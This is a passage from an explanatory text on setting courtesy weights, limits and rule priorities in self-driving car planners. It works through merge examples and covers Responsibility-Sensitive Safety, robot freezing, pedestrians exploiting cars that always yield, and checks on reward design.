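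The same thing happens whenever the curve of efficient trade-offs has a dent. According to Das and Dennis, minimising weighted sums finds points on every part of the curve only if the curve is convex, meaning here that it has no dents. Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*, show the problem arising with just two obstacles. They planned a robot's routes past them, trading route length against distance from the nearest obstacle. A weighted sum found only a small part of the efficient routes, and no choice of weights gave the intermediate ones. Dents arise because a robot can pass an obstacle on one side or the other but cannot blend the two routes. Merging ahead of a driver or behind her is the same kind of choice.

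Whether the missing plans matter depends on what the designer believes about inconvenience. If every unit of it is equally bad, there is a single correct exchange rate, and at that rate the late merge is worse than one of its neighbours, so the weighted sum has lost nothing. But a designer may well think that one hard stop is much worse than several light touches on the brake. In that case, the problem is that the objective adds up raw inconvenience, and changing that term can fix it. If the planner squares the inconvenience, the four plans score 36, 4, 1.44 and 0, and the planner chooses the late merge for any λ between about 0.98 and 1.74.

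Wilde and colleagues propose a *weighted maximum* instead. The planner multiplies each term by its weight, takes the larger result as the plan's score, and picks the plan with the lowest score. With a weight of 1 on own cost and 5 on inconvenience, cutting in scores 30, the wide gap 10, the late merge 6.5 and waiting 9, so the car chooses the late merge. For any efficient plan, there are weights that will select it, even if it lies in a dent in the trade-off curve. However, only the larger term counts, apart from a small tie-breaker, so a big improvement in the other hardly affects the choice. The calculation can also be harder. Wilde and colleagues prove that finding the best path through a network of road segments under this rule is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the network grows. *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization Using Large Neighbourhood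 Search* (2026) is an attempt to make the search practical.

### Hard limits and shadow prices

A *hard limit* is a bound that a plan may not cross whatever it would gain elsewhere. With a limit of 1.5 on inconvenience, the planner discards cutting in and the wide gap, and then takes the cheaper of the other two plans, which is the late merge. Other limits give other plans:

| Limit on inconvenience | Plan chosen |
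|---|---|
| 6 or more | Cut in close |
| From 2 to just under 6 | Wide gap |
| From 1.2 to just under 2 | Late merge |
| Below 1.2 | Wait |

So limits can reach all four plans, while weights on raw inconvenience reach only three.

In well-behaved problems, a limit and a weight are two ways of specifying the same behaviour. Suppose the car can choose any level of inconvenience x between 0 and 4, and that its own cost is

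1 + (4 − x)²/2

The car's cost falls as it imposes more on the driver, but each further unit lowers it by less. Under a limit of 2, the car uses the whole allowance, so x is 2. Raising the limit slightly would then lower the car's cost by 2 per unit. Mathematicians call this rate the *Lagrange multiplier*, and economists call it the *shadow price* of the limit. If the designer replaces the limit with a weight λ of 2, the total becomes 1 + (4 − x)²/2 + 2x, which is also lowest when x is 2. Likewise, a limit of 1 corresponds to a weight of 3.

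We can check a limit that sounds modest by looking at its shadow price. If the shadow price is very high, the car is giving up a great deal for each unit of inconvenience it spares others.

Limits and weights no longer match when the trade-off curve has a dent. In the smooth example, each time the limit tightens, the car gives up more per unit of inconvenience saved than it did the time before. In the merge with four plans, the car gives up 3.125 per unit when it moves from the wide gap to the late merge, but only 2.08 when it moves from the late merge to waiting. Any weight large enough to justify the first change also justifies the second, so a car using a weight never chooses the late merge.

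Even in well-behaved problems, a limit matches a particular weight in only one situation. Suppose heavier traffic doubles the cost to the car of giving way, so that its own cost becomes 1 + (4 − x)². With a limit of 2, the driver's inconvenience stays at 2, but the shadow price rises from 2 to 4. With a λ of 2, the price stays at 2, but her inconvenience rises to 3. A weight keeps the exchange rate constant and lets the burden on other people vary, whereas a limit caps that burden however much worse off it leaves the passenger.

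### What can go wrong with a limit

A limit is itself a meta-parameter. Nothing in the merge shows why the bound should be 1.5 and not 2.5, which would produce the wide gap. A limit also makes no distinction between levels of inconvenience within the bound. If another plan had an own cost of 6.4 and an inconvenience of exactly 1.5, the car would prefer it to the late merge, reducing its own cost by 0.1 but adding 0.3 to the driver's inconvenience.

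A limit of zero, under which the car never inconveniences anyone, works in the merge because the car can wait. But if the left lane is an unbroken queue, merging behind one driver means merging in front of the next. Every plan that gets the car into the lane then exceeds the limit, and the planner may freeze. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, considered a similar rule, which allows a lane change only where everyone else could continue uninterrupted. They rejected it as over-cautious for most societies because the car would block traffic.

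A very large λ can have the same effect because the courtesy term of Sun and colleagues has a cut-off. In the smooth example, the shadow price of a zero limit is 4, so any λ of 4 or more keeps inconvenience at zero. If the designer squared the courtesy term, the best x would be 4/(1 + 2λ), which is about 0.19 when λ is 10 and 0.02 when λ is 100, but never zero. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, prove more generally that a penalty proportional to a violation can enforce a limit exactly with a finite weight, but a squared penalty cannot if the limit has a non-zero shadow price.

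Engineers often use this result to build a *soft limit*, which puts a weight only on the excess over a bound. For the merge, the planner could minimise

own cost + w · max{0, inconvenience − 1.5}

The car chooses the late merge whenever w is above 5. If traffic leaves only plans that exceed the limit of 1.5, the planner can still return the best of them. The designer now has to set both the limit and w, but the exact value of w often matters little once it is large enough.

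### Putting the rules in order

Another approach is to rank the goals instead of weighting them. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe the system they used at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. Each *rule* is a function that gives an outcome a violation score, with 0 for full compliance. For example, the score for a speed limit might be the time spent above it, so that a car forced to speed keeps the violation short. A *rulebook* is a set of such rules with an order of priority. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less.

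If the rules form a single ranked list, the planner compares plans on the top rule and uses the next one only to break ties. This is called a *lexicographic* order because a dictionary orders words the same way, letter by letter. Censi and colleagues demonstrated it on a research car that had to pass a stationary vehicle. When clearance ranked above keeping to the lane, the planned path crossed the lane boundary to leave more room. With the ranks reversed, the car stayed in its lane and passed closer. The engineers did not have to decide how many centimetres of clearance were worth a centimetre over the line.

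Rulebooks avoid the main weakness of hard limits because they do not treat any plan as impossible. If every option is bad, the planner takes the least bad one. In one experiment, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second, too close to avoid both. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. When the top rule covered only collisions for which the car would be at fault, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way. That impact would have been faster, so the order of the rules can make a large difference.

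Censi and colleagues let a designer leave two rules unranked relative to each other if the designer has no view on which should come first, though developers have to resolve such gaps before a planner can use the rulebook. Rules can also share a rank, and then they need weights. For a lane change near a junction, the engineers combined a penalty for changing lanes too late with one for turning sharply, and the weight on the second penalty affected the path. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) explains that an ordinary weighted sum corresponds to a rulebook in which all the rules have equal rank.

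*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends the idea to plans whose outcomes are uncertain. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenarios for driving software, allows the ranking to vary with the situation, just as a weight can. For an ambulance on duty, for instance, progress may rank above keeping to the correct side of the road.

Courtesy fits badly into a strict order. In the merge, the car waits if inconvenience ranks above its own cost and cuts in close if it ranks below, so neither order produces the wide gap or the late merge. A strict order also lets a trivial gain on a higher rule outweigh any loss on a lower one. Suppose a new plan cost the car 4 and inconvenienced the driver by only 0.01. If inconvenience ranked first, the car would still wait, at an extra cost of 5, to spare her that 0.01.

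A threshold removes much of this difficulty. If the top rule scores only inconvenience above 1.5, the late merge and waiting both score 0, and the car's own cost breaks the tie in favour of the late merge. The clearance rule in the experiment with the stationary vehicle likewise gives no credit for distance beyond a set amount. But the designer has to choose the threshold, and trivial gains are a problem again above it.

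Halder and colleagues reduce that problem by rounding. Their planner sorts each violation into a limited number of levels, so small differences usually count as ties, and then packs the levels into one number. With ten levels per rule, for example, levels of 2, 0 and 7 on three rules would become 207, though the planner itself uses binary digits. Comparing these numbers gives the same result as comparing the rules in order, because even the worst score on the lower rules can't add up to one step on the top rule. The method needs the rounding because, as *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) shows, no formula for combining the terms into a single score can recover the lexicographic optimum in general when plans vary continuously. The drawback of rounding is that two nearly identical plans can fall on either side of a boundary between levels.

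### Can large weights imitate a strict order?

Many engineers approximate a strict order with widely separated weights, such as 100 for safety, 10 for traffic law and 1 for comfort. This is attractive because the planner solves only one optimisation problem at each step. An exact lexicographic planner solves one for each rank and another for performance, each constrained by the solutions to the earlier ones.

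Hajieghrary and colleagues at Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company, examined when the approximation is exact. For convex problems, they worked out the full set of weights that reproduce the strict order at a given moment, and tested the result on recorded driving. In nine of the eleven scenario types where they could calibrate weights, the central values were equal or in a ratio of about 2:1:1. In the other two, safety needed 168 and 1,503 times the weight of the other tiers. The usual ratio of 100:10:1 matched neither group.

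The more telling error was at the bottom of the ranking, where the conventional setting gave the comfort rules a weight of 10. Comfort ranked below safety and law but above performance, which had a weight of 1. In two types of scenario, the comfort rules needed a weight of at least 89 to stay above performance. Designers who focus on the gaps between rules can overlook the gap between the lowest rule and the car's own progress. A courtesy rule near the bottom of a ranking would also risk having too little weight to outrank that progress.

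The right weights also changed quickly. No episode had a single set of weights that worked at every sampled moment, and weights calibrated at one moment were valid at another in only 39% of comparisons. In an episode that the researchers sampled every tenth of a second, most sets were no longer valid by the next sample. These results show, on realistic scenes, how shadow prices drift as traffic changes.

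However, a car with inexact weights does not necessarily drive badly. When Hajieghrary and colleagues compared calibrated weights with conventional ones in simulation, the calibrated weights gave better compliance with the ranked rules in five types of scenario and worse compliance in four, with two ties, so calibration brought no clear improvement. The evidence casts doubt on the claim that fixed weights enforce a strict order, but it is less informative about how a car with such weights will drive.

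### A limit based on physics: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known set of hard limits for self-driving cars is *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, or RSS, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye. It turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas, starting from five common-sense rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not take the right of way when others have not given it, be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

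The rule about hitting someone from behind becomes a minimum following distance. It assumes a worst case in which the front car brakes hard, the rear car speeds up until its driver or software reacts, and the rear car then brakes only moderately until it stops:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + ρa)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

If the result is negative, the required distance is zero. The rear and front cars' speeds are vᵣ and v_f, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is its greatest acceleration during that time, b is the least braking it will then apply, and B is the hardest braking expected of the front car. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, and the third gives its stopping distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last term subtracts the front car's stopping distance.

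For example, let both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ at 0.5 seconds, a at 2 m/s², b at 4 m/s² and B at 8 m/s². The distance is then 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Changed assumption | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40 m |
| Response time of 0.8 s | 50 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 45 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 65 m |
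| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 22 m |

When the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car may accelerate up to its limit during the response time, but must then brake at b or harder until the distance is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this procedure never hits the one in front, provided the front car does not reverse or brake harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result with a computer-checked proof for distances along the lane. A weight alone cannot guarantee this, because a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh any finite penalty.

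The guarantee holds only when its assumptions do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a very high B covers more real cases but makes the car extremely defensive, and that an infinite B would prevent traffic from flowing normally. *ScenePilot* (2026) calls the formulas intentionally conservative, which suits a safety guarantee. To generate difficult test scenes, it instead uses distances nearer the physical limits, because the standard formulas would classify too many survivable situations as dangerous.

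Other researchers try to fit the parameters to the conditions. *SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting how traffic will move, uses a response time of 0.8 seconds on highways and estimates acceleration and braking limits from the recorded paths of nearby vehicles. *VLM-CASE* (2026) adapts the safety distances with a model that interprets images and text, and argues that fixed values will be unsafe or too cautious when conditions change. It cites calibration studies in which parameters that matched average human driving risked being too lax in bad conditions and too strict in good ones. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies the safety model to cars that hand over some of their computing to outside machines.

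RSS leaves most questions of courtesy open. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes it as separating assertive driving, which is acceptable, from aggressive driving, which is not, and calls this a social distinction because it depends on what a particular society accepts. An acceptable merge can still make someone brake. In the worked example, suppose that only cutting in close violates the RSS distance. The planner then rejects that option at every λ, but RSS does not rank the wide gap, the late merge and waiting.

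A designer can use a weight to choose among the plans that remain. The car takes the wide gap if λ is below 2.5 and waits if it is higher. If the designer thinks that an inconvenience of 2 is too much to impose on anyone but that waiting is excessive, no weight on raw inconvenience will help, but a soft limit at 1.5 will. For most planners, it makes sense to use hard limits for danger, where a guarantee is worth some lost time, a weight for everyday trade-offs, and a soft limit for impositions that no saving to the passenger should justify when a milder plan exists.

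## Recognising a weight that is too low or too high

A car whose courtesy weight is too low can look excellent in its own records. It merges quickly, arrives on time and hits nobody because the drivers around it brake. An engineer has to measure the car's effect on other people to find the error. A weight that is too high is easier to notice from inside the car, because the car waits, misses its turning or holds up the traffic behind it. But several other faults cause the same behaviour, and changing the weight does not fix them.

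### When other drivers do the braking

In Sun and colleagues' lane-change simulations, the selfish car cut in so close that the human driver had to brake. With a higher courtesy weight, λ, the car left a wider gap or merged behind the human driver, depending on its starting speed. The two starting speeds they tried correspond to about 31 and 32 km/h at full scale. Because such a small difference can change the manoeuvre, a single merge is weak evidence about the weight.

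The researchers found the same contrast when the car turned left across the path of an oncoming driver. The selfish car turned at once and forced her to brake. The courteous car drove to the middle of the junction, waited for her to pass and then turned. Waiting does not mean that λ is too high, since drivers who turn across traffic normally have to give way. If the car also ignored a later gap long enough for it to turn without affecting anyone, λ could not be the cause, because the courtesy term for using that gap is zero, whatever the weight.

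These simulations show the effect of λ when the other driver behaves exactly as the planner predicts. A real driver may brake late or speed up to close the gap.

One useful measure on real roads is how much speed the driver behind loses just after a merge. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, calculated this from traffic recorded by Waymo's self-driving cars. When one human driver cut in ahead of another, the driver behind lost a median of 1.4 km/h over the next two seconds. If drivers behind an automated car regularly lose much more than this when it merges, the car is imposing more on them than people impose on each other. A single hard stop is weak evidence, because people brake for many reasons.

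### Six weights tested on people

Bansal and colleagues tested the whole range of the selfishness factor α, from a car that counted only its own reward to one that counted only the human driver's. They recruited 21 people and kept the 19 who had a driving licence. Each participant used a keyboard to drive a simulated car, viewed from above. Their car and the planner's car started side by side and had to swap lanes before the road ended, which was after 100 metres in some trials and 200 in others. The planner's car signalled its intended lane with its indicator, and the researchers did not tell participants that software was driving it.

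Each person drove 18 trials, with the road length and one of six values of α chosen at random. The researchers recorded 325 trials in all. A trial counted as a failure for either car if it did not reach its lane in time:

| Selfishness factor α | Automated car failed | Human driver failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fully unselfish) | 52.2% | 15.2% |
| 0.2 | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| 0.4 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 0.6 | 2.1% | 4.3% |
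| 0.8 | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 (fully selfish) | 6.7% | 8.3% |

Both cars failed least often when α was 0.6, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.67. The human drivers also merged significantly faster at 0.6 than at 1, although their average reward was highest at 0.4.

The selfish car did worse by its own standard than a car that shared, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to its predictions. At an α of 1, the planner predicted that the human would help the car, and when she didn't, it had to keep changing its plan. Part of the selfish car's poor result may come from a bad model of the driver rather than the weight itself.

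The difference between 0.6 and 1 also amounts to only about three trials, since the percentages match one failure by the automated car in 47 trials at 0.6 and four in 60 at 1. The result for the fully unselfish car, which failed in 24 of 46 trials, is much more reliable.

That car failed because its objective did not favour either lane. The human's reward depended on which lane she was in and on avoiding a collision, so once she was safely across, the automated car's position did not affect the total. The planner broke ties at random and replanned every 0.2 seconds. In one recorded trial, the car started to steer towards its lane, turned back and then wandered, even though the human had already merged and left the way clear.

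After each trial, participants said whether the other car had been considerate of their goals. They rated the fully unselfish car the least considerate of the six settings. Across the other five, fewer people said yes as the car became more selfish. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people call a driver considerate only if the driver seems rational, and participants could see the fully unselfish car signal for a lane and then not take it. Its erratic steering may also explain why the human drivers failed most often at this setting.

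This kind of dithering is a sign that the car's own goal has too little influence. It was far less of a problem at an α of 0.2, even though the car still gave the human four times as much weight as itself. In Sun and colleagues' formula, the car's own cost always has a weight of 1, so if two plans are equally good for the other driver, the car picks the one that gets it where it is going. With a very large λ, such a car might wait far too long, but it should not wander once the road is clear.

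The study tested only one scenario, a lane swap between two vehicles, so it does not establish 0.6 as a good setting for real cars. In a lane swap, each driver benefits when the other gets out of the way, but a driver who only wants to continue straight has less to gain from cooperating. Participants' answers about safety showed no clear trend, which the researchers attributed to the detached view from above.

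### When generosity stops helping

A weight on risk can also be too high. In simulations by Tolksdorf and colleagues, an altruistic planner, which considered only other people's risk, led to higher total risk than a balanced one, which also considered its own.

Of the 683 scenarios, 547 took place at a T-junction where the car had to turn. In a typical case, the selfish car turned before the other traffic arrived, while the balanced and altruistic cars stopped to let a vehicle pass. The averages for the T-junction show how much each approach cost the car:

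| Risk that the planner minimised | Distance travelled | Distance to the nearest vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 52.3 m | 4.1 m |
| The average of its own and others' | 51.7–52.0 m | 4.1–4.2 m |
| Others' only | 46.4–51.2 m | 3.6–4.0 m |

Across three assumptions about how well other people could predict the car, the balanced car lost at most about 1% of its progress. The altruistic car lost up to 11% and ended up closer to other vehicles. Across all the scenarios, it did not consistently reduce the risk to others much more than the balanced car did. A designer can look for this pattern by raising a weight in steps. The weight is too high when further increases keep making the car worse off but hardly benefit other people.

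Distance travelled does not reliably show by itself whether the weight is too low or too high. In the merging scenarios, the altruistic car travelled further than the selfish one (99.7 metres against 92.6) when the other drivers could predict it well. The results may also exaggerate the danger of being too generous, because real drivers, unlike the simulated ones, would usually brake or steer around a car stopped in their way.

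### Robots that freeze

A planner can also stop because it has the wrong model of other people. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, described the *freezing robot problem*. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. Trautman and Krause found that prediction accuracy and uncertainty "have little to do with" the problem, so predicting people's movements more accurately would do little to fix it.

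A robot can freeze in a crowd when its planner does not account for people making room, the same problem that kept older self-driving cars from merging. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that even a robot with exact predictions of everyone's path could freeze if its planner did not model cooperation.

Changing the courtesy weight does not help. In the merge from the previous section, the wide-gap plan costs the car 4 and inconveniences the driver by 2, because she eases off slightly to let the car in. Waiting costs the car 9. Now suppose the planner wrongly predicts that she will hold her speed and hit the car, which adds 50 to the cost for each of them:

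- If the planner expects her to make room, merging scores 4 + 2λ, so the car merges whenever λ is below 2.5.
- If the planner expects a collision, merging scores 54 + 52λ, so the car waits even when λ is 0.

Setting λ to zero in a simulator therefore shows which fault a car has, because an over-courteous car starts to merge while a frozen one still waits. A low enough weight on safety would get the frozen car moving, but only because the planner would then choose a manoeuvre that it predicts will end in a crash.

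Trautman, Ma and colleagues later tested the diagnosis with a real robot in 488 runs through dense crowds, reported in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*. At densities near one person per square metre, a planner with a model of cooperation performed about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A planner without such a model behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A simpler planner that only reacted to nearby obstacles failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

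A frozen robot may still move. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) describes the same fault in thinner crowds, where it can look too cautious, as when a car creeps across a junction, or too aggressive, as when a robot joins a stream of pedestrians too fast. It can therefore resemble a weight that is too high or too low. According to *Frozone* (2020), a frozen robot may also move back and forth indefinitely, much like Bansal's fully unselfish car. An engineer can tell these two apart by removing everyone else from the scene. The frozen robot then drives off, but the unselfish car keeps wandering because it has no goal of its own.

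*Frozone* offers another remedy, which does not assume that people will cooperate. It identifies pedestrians who might block the robot and steers away from them early, at least in crowds of up to one person per square metre. Like modelling cooperation, this changes the planner's method rather than its weights.

### Expecting too much cooperation

The opposite modelling error makes a car look selfish. Suppose the planner predicts that the driver will hardly mind either kind of merge, and scores her inconvenience at 0.5 whether the car cuts in close or leaves a wide gap. Cutting in then scores 2 + 0.5λ and the wide gap 4 + 0.5λ, so the car never chooses the wide gap. Raising λ has no effect until it passes 14, when the car starts waiting, which scores 9. Adjusting λ can therefore make this car timid instead of pushy, but can't make it leave a wide gap.

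Engineers can check the weight by comparing the planner's predictions with what happened. If the planner predicted hard braking and merged anyway, the weight is probably too low. If it predicted almost no braking and the driver braked hard, the engineers need to correct the model before they adjust λ. The choice of baseline can also hide an inconvenience that the planner predicted correctly, as the carry-on baseline did in the right-turn example.

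### Do people take advantage of cars that always yield?

A weight that worked well in testing might become too high later, if people learn how readily the car yields. Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, made this argument using the game of *chicken*, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. Pedestrians play a similar game at a crossing. They usually give way, even when they have priority, because they fear that a human driver may be drunk or not paying attention. Self-driving cars take away that fear, so pedestrians can cross whenever they like, provided the car has room to stop.

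Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022), in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, illustrate the incentive with invented numbers. A pedestrian gains 1 by crossing first, loses 1 by waiting and loses 1,000 in a crash. If p is the probability that the car yields, crossing is the better choice when

p − 1,000(1 − p) > −1, which gives p > 0.998

So this pedestrian would wait for a car that failed to yield just once in 400 encounters, but would have no reason to wait for one that always yielded. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which pedestrians hesitate in front of a human driver but cross more boldly in front of an automated car.

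Fox, Camara and colleagues developed the argument further in 2018 with their *sequential chicken* model, which *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020) reviews. A car and a pedestrian approach the point where their paths cross, and at each step both choose whether to slow down. If only one slows down, the other goes first. If neither does, both incur a large penalty, measured in seconds of lost time. The best strategy for each is to slow down with a probability that rises towards one half as they get closer. There is always a small chance that neither will yield, and without this threat neither would have a reason to give way.

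Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, ran the first test of this model with a real vehicle. They asked 27 people to cross its path 20 times each. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and participants had to take small steps to keep them slow too. When the two were on course to meet, the pedestrian went first 57% of the time. People became more likely to yield as they got closer, much as the model predicts, but the penalty that best fitted their behaviour was only 3 seconds. The researchers would expect the penalty for a real collision to be millions of seconds. They suggest that people were avoiding an uncomfortably close encounter, or trusted the safety operator on board to stop the vehicle.

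That operator had to make three emergency stops. The participants involved reported that they had tested the operator on purpose and would not have been so aggressive otherwise. This is a small but direct example of people pushing in because they expect a vehicle to stop. But the experiment had no vehicle that always yielded, so it cannot show how much difference a threat makes.

Şahin and colleagues made such a comparison in virtual reality. They asked 36 people to deliver pizzas across a busy road and told them that automated cars would always stop, while human drivers might not. Participants had an estimated 73% chance of stepping into a gap in the traffic if the next car was automated and 26% if a person was driving it. The second figure leaves out crossings made after participants signalled to the driver and the driver stopped. With those included, people crossed in 71% of trials with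 an automated car and 57% with a human driver. When the researchers compared only situations in which the human driver would also stop, the rates were almost the same, at 71% and 72%. So participants were responding to the risk of being hit rather than to automation itself.

The researchers had described the cars' behaviour in advance, so their experiment shows what people do once they know that a car will stop, but not how quickly they would learn this in traffic. Surveys of people with little experience of automated cars have had conflicting results. *Wait or cross?* (2026) cites a 2022 survey by Zhao and colleagues in which 493 Australians were more willing to take a risk in front of an automated vehicle. In *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* (2025), pedestrians were more cautious in front of automated vehicles in two out of three scenarios. Şahin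 and colleagues suggest that unfamiliarity may be why some earlier participants hesitated longer in front of automated cars.

Drivers also differ in how they treat automated cars. Ma and Zhang (2022), in *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, showed 36 drivers videos of traffic and asked what they would do, rather than observing them drive. The 12 who scored as aggressive on a questionnaire were more likely to say they would take advantage of an automated car than of a human driver, while the 12 defensive drivers answered alike for both.

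For field evidence, Alhuraish and colleagues compared 706 cases in which a human driver cut in ahead of a Waymo car with 3,172 in which one cut in ahead of another human driver. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo car and 9.57 metres in front of the human drivers. Among cars travelling at 40 to 65 km/h, the gaps were 7.51 and 9.25 metres. They also cite a 2022 field experiment by Soni, Reddy and colleagues (a different Soni), in which drivers accepted smaller gaps around an automated vehicle.

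The difference of about two metres could mean that drivers exploit the automated car, or that they correctly judge it to be less dangerous because it brakes smoothly. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge both explanations and note that the automated car also leaves more room ahead of itself, which may affect how people merge. Some details suggest that drivers were not exploiting it recklessly. Gaps under 5 metres were less common in front of the automated car, at 9.1% against 14.4%. Drivers who cut in ahead of it were typically travelling about 7 km/h faster than it was, compared with 4 km/h faster when the car behind had a human driver. They therefore pulled away more quickly, which makes a short gap safer. The data do not show whether drivers' behaviour changed as they got used to the cars.

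Even if people do exploit automated cars, lowering λ may not stop them. A purely selfish car also brakes for someone who has stepped into the road, because its objective includes the cost of a crash. λ has more influence while a pedestrian is still at the kerb and the car could either slow down to let her cross or continue. An engineer can therefore check whether most of the car's delay comes from people who had already stepped out or from people it let cross from the kerb, since only the second kind of delay is clearly due to courtesy.

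Researchers have proposed other remedies. Şahin and colleagues found that a police officer's presence cut the estimated chance of crossing from 38% to 16%, even though the officer stopped people only half the time. Soni and Fox suggest that a car could replace the threat of a collision with a milder one, such as coming uncomfortably close. But the car would then deliberately cause some of the discomfort that a courtesy term normally penalises, and it would need a hard limit to keep the threat harmless.

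The weight may not need fixing at all. In a summary of the work, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball considers fences and stricter enforcement, but also suggests that cities could give more of their streets to pedestrians and move drop-off points to the edge of busy districts. On a street given over to pedestrians, a car that keeps stopping for people may have the right weight. People may also wait rather than step out if they can't tell whether a person or a computer is driving, a caveat from Millard-Ball that The Drive reports in *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell*.

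### Telling the causes apart

The simulator tests below require simulated people who react to the car, because nobody in a fixed recording makes room for it or brakes.

| Sign | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers brake hard after the car merges | λ is too low, or the planner expects too much cooperation | Compare the braking that the planner predicted with what happened |
| The car waits when most drivers would go | λ is too high, or the planner expects nobody to make room | Set λ to zero in a simulator; if the car still waits, λ is not the cause |
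| The car steers back and forth without finishing | Its own goal has too little weight, or it is freezing | Remove everyone else from the scene; a frozen car drives off |
| The car's costs rise with λ but other people hardly benefit | λ is too high | Lower λ in steps until other people's costs start to rise |
| People step out or cut in more often each month | They have learned that the car will stop | Track gaps in front of the car and in front of human drivers at similar speeds |

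## Setting the weight by hand and checking it

A designer can catch many bad courtesy weights on paper by working out which of two drives scores better under the objective. The designer can then try values of the weight, λ, in a simulator, starting high and lowering it until the car makes reasonable progress. The last step is to test the chosen value in situations not used for tuning. Each step has weaknesses, and the first takes the least work.

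### Eight checks on an objective

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely, writing to the researchers for details the papers left out. They proposed eight checks, which work equally well on a planner's cost function. An objective that fails any of the first four has a fault, while failing any of the last four is a warning. The right-hand column adds examples for courtesy.

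| Check | Question to ask | Example with courtesy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shaping | Does the objective reward a way of driving instead of a result? | A reward for keeping far from other cars, whether or not anyone minds |
| 2. Preference order | Does it give the better score to a drive that people agree is worse? | Making someone brake hard to save one second |
| 3. Indifference point | How much risk does it accept in return for progress? | The number of hard stops it trades for a minute saved |
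| 4. Loophole | Does the car keep doing something odd that scores well? | Blocking one vehicle to spare another any delay |
| 5. Missing term | Does an outcome that matters have no term? | Nothing for a cyclist's discomfort |
| 6. Redundant term | Do two terms count the same outcome? | A near miss that counts under both safety and courtesy |
| 7. Trial and error | Did the designer adjust the weights until the car behaved? | A higher λ to make up for bad predictions |
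| 8. Incomplete description | Could an outsider rebuild the objective from the written account? | A published λ with no baseline or units |

The first check is for *reward shaping*, the practice of adding hints to help a system learn faster. At least 13 of the 19 papers did this. One penalised every lane change, which would also discourage the car from moving away from someone driving erratically. Following such a hint usually goes along with good driving, but a strong optimiser will follow it even when it leads to bad driving. Measuring courtesy by the speed another driver loses is therefore safer than rewarding a wide gap.

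### Asking which drive is better

The preference-order check starts with two outcomes that almost everyone would rank the same way. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. They could estimate scores for both cars using the objectives from nine of the ten papers, and the car that crashed scored higher under seven of those nine.

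One of the seven came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gave the car 1 point for each metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 points for the worst possible collision damage. On a one-kilometre trip, the drive that ended in a crash scored about 501, and staying parked scored 0. Another of the seven was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

A designer can run the same check on λ. In the earlier merge example, if people agree that the wide gap is better than cutting in close, λ must be above 0.5. If they also agree that the wide gap is better than waiting, λ must be below 2.5. These easy judgements don't help the designer choose between 0.6 and 2.4. Narrowing the range takes harder comparisons, on which people are less likely to agree.

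Comparisons can also show that a term has the wrong form. Suppose a taxi service earns points in proportion to the share of each route it completes. A service that always drops passengers off halfway then scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second for their own commutes. Changing the weight on progress can't make the second service score higher than the first, because the two have equal scores on that term.

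*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns this check into a measurement of how closely a reward function agrees with a person's ranking of behaviours. The result depends on the ranking, so it could mislead a designer if the person's answers do not reflect what they believe.

### Finding the indifference point

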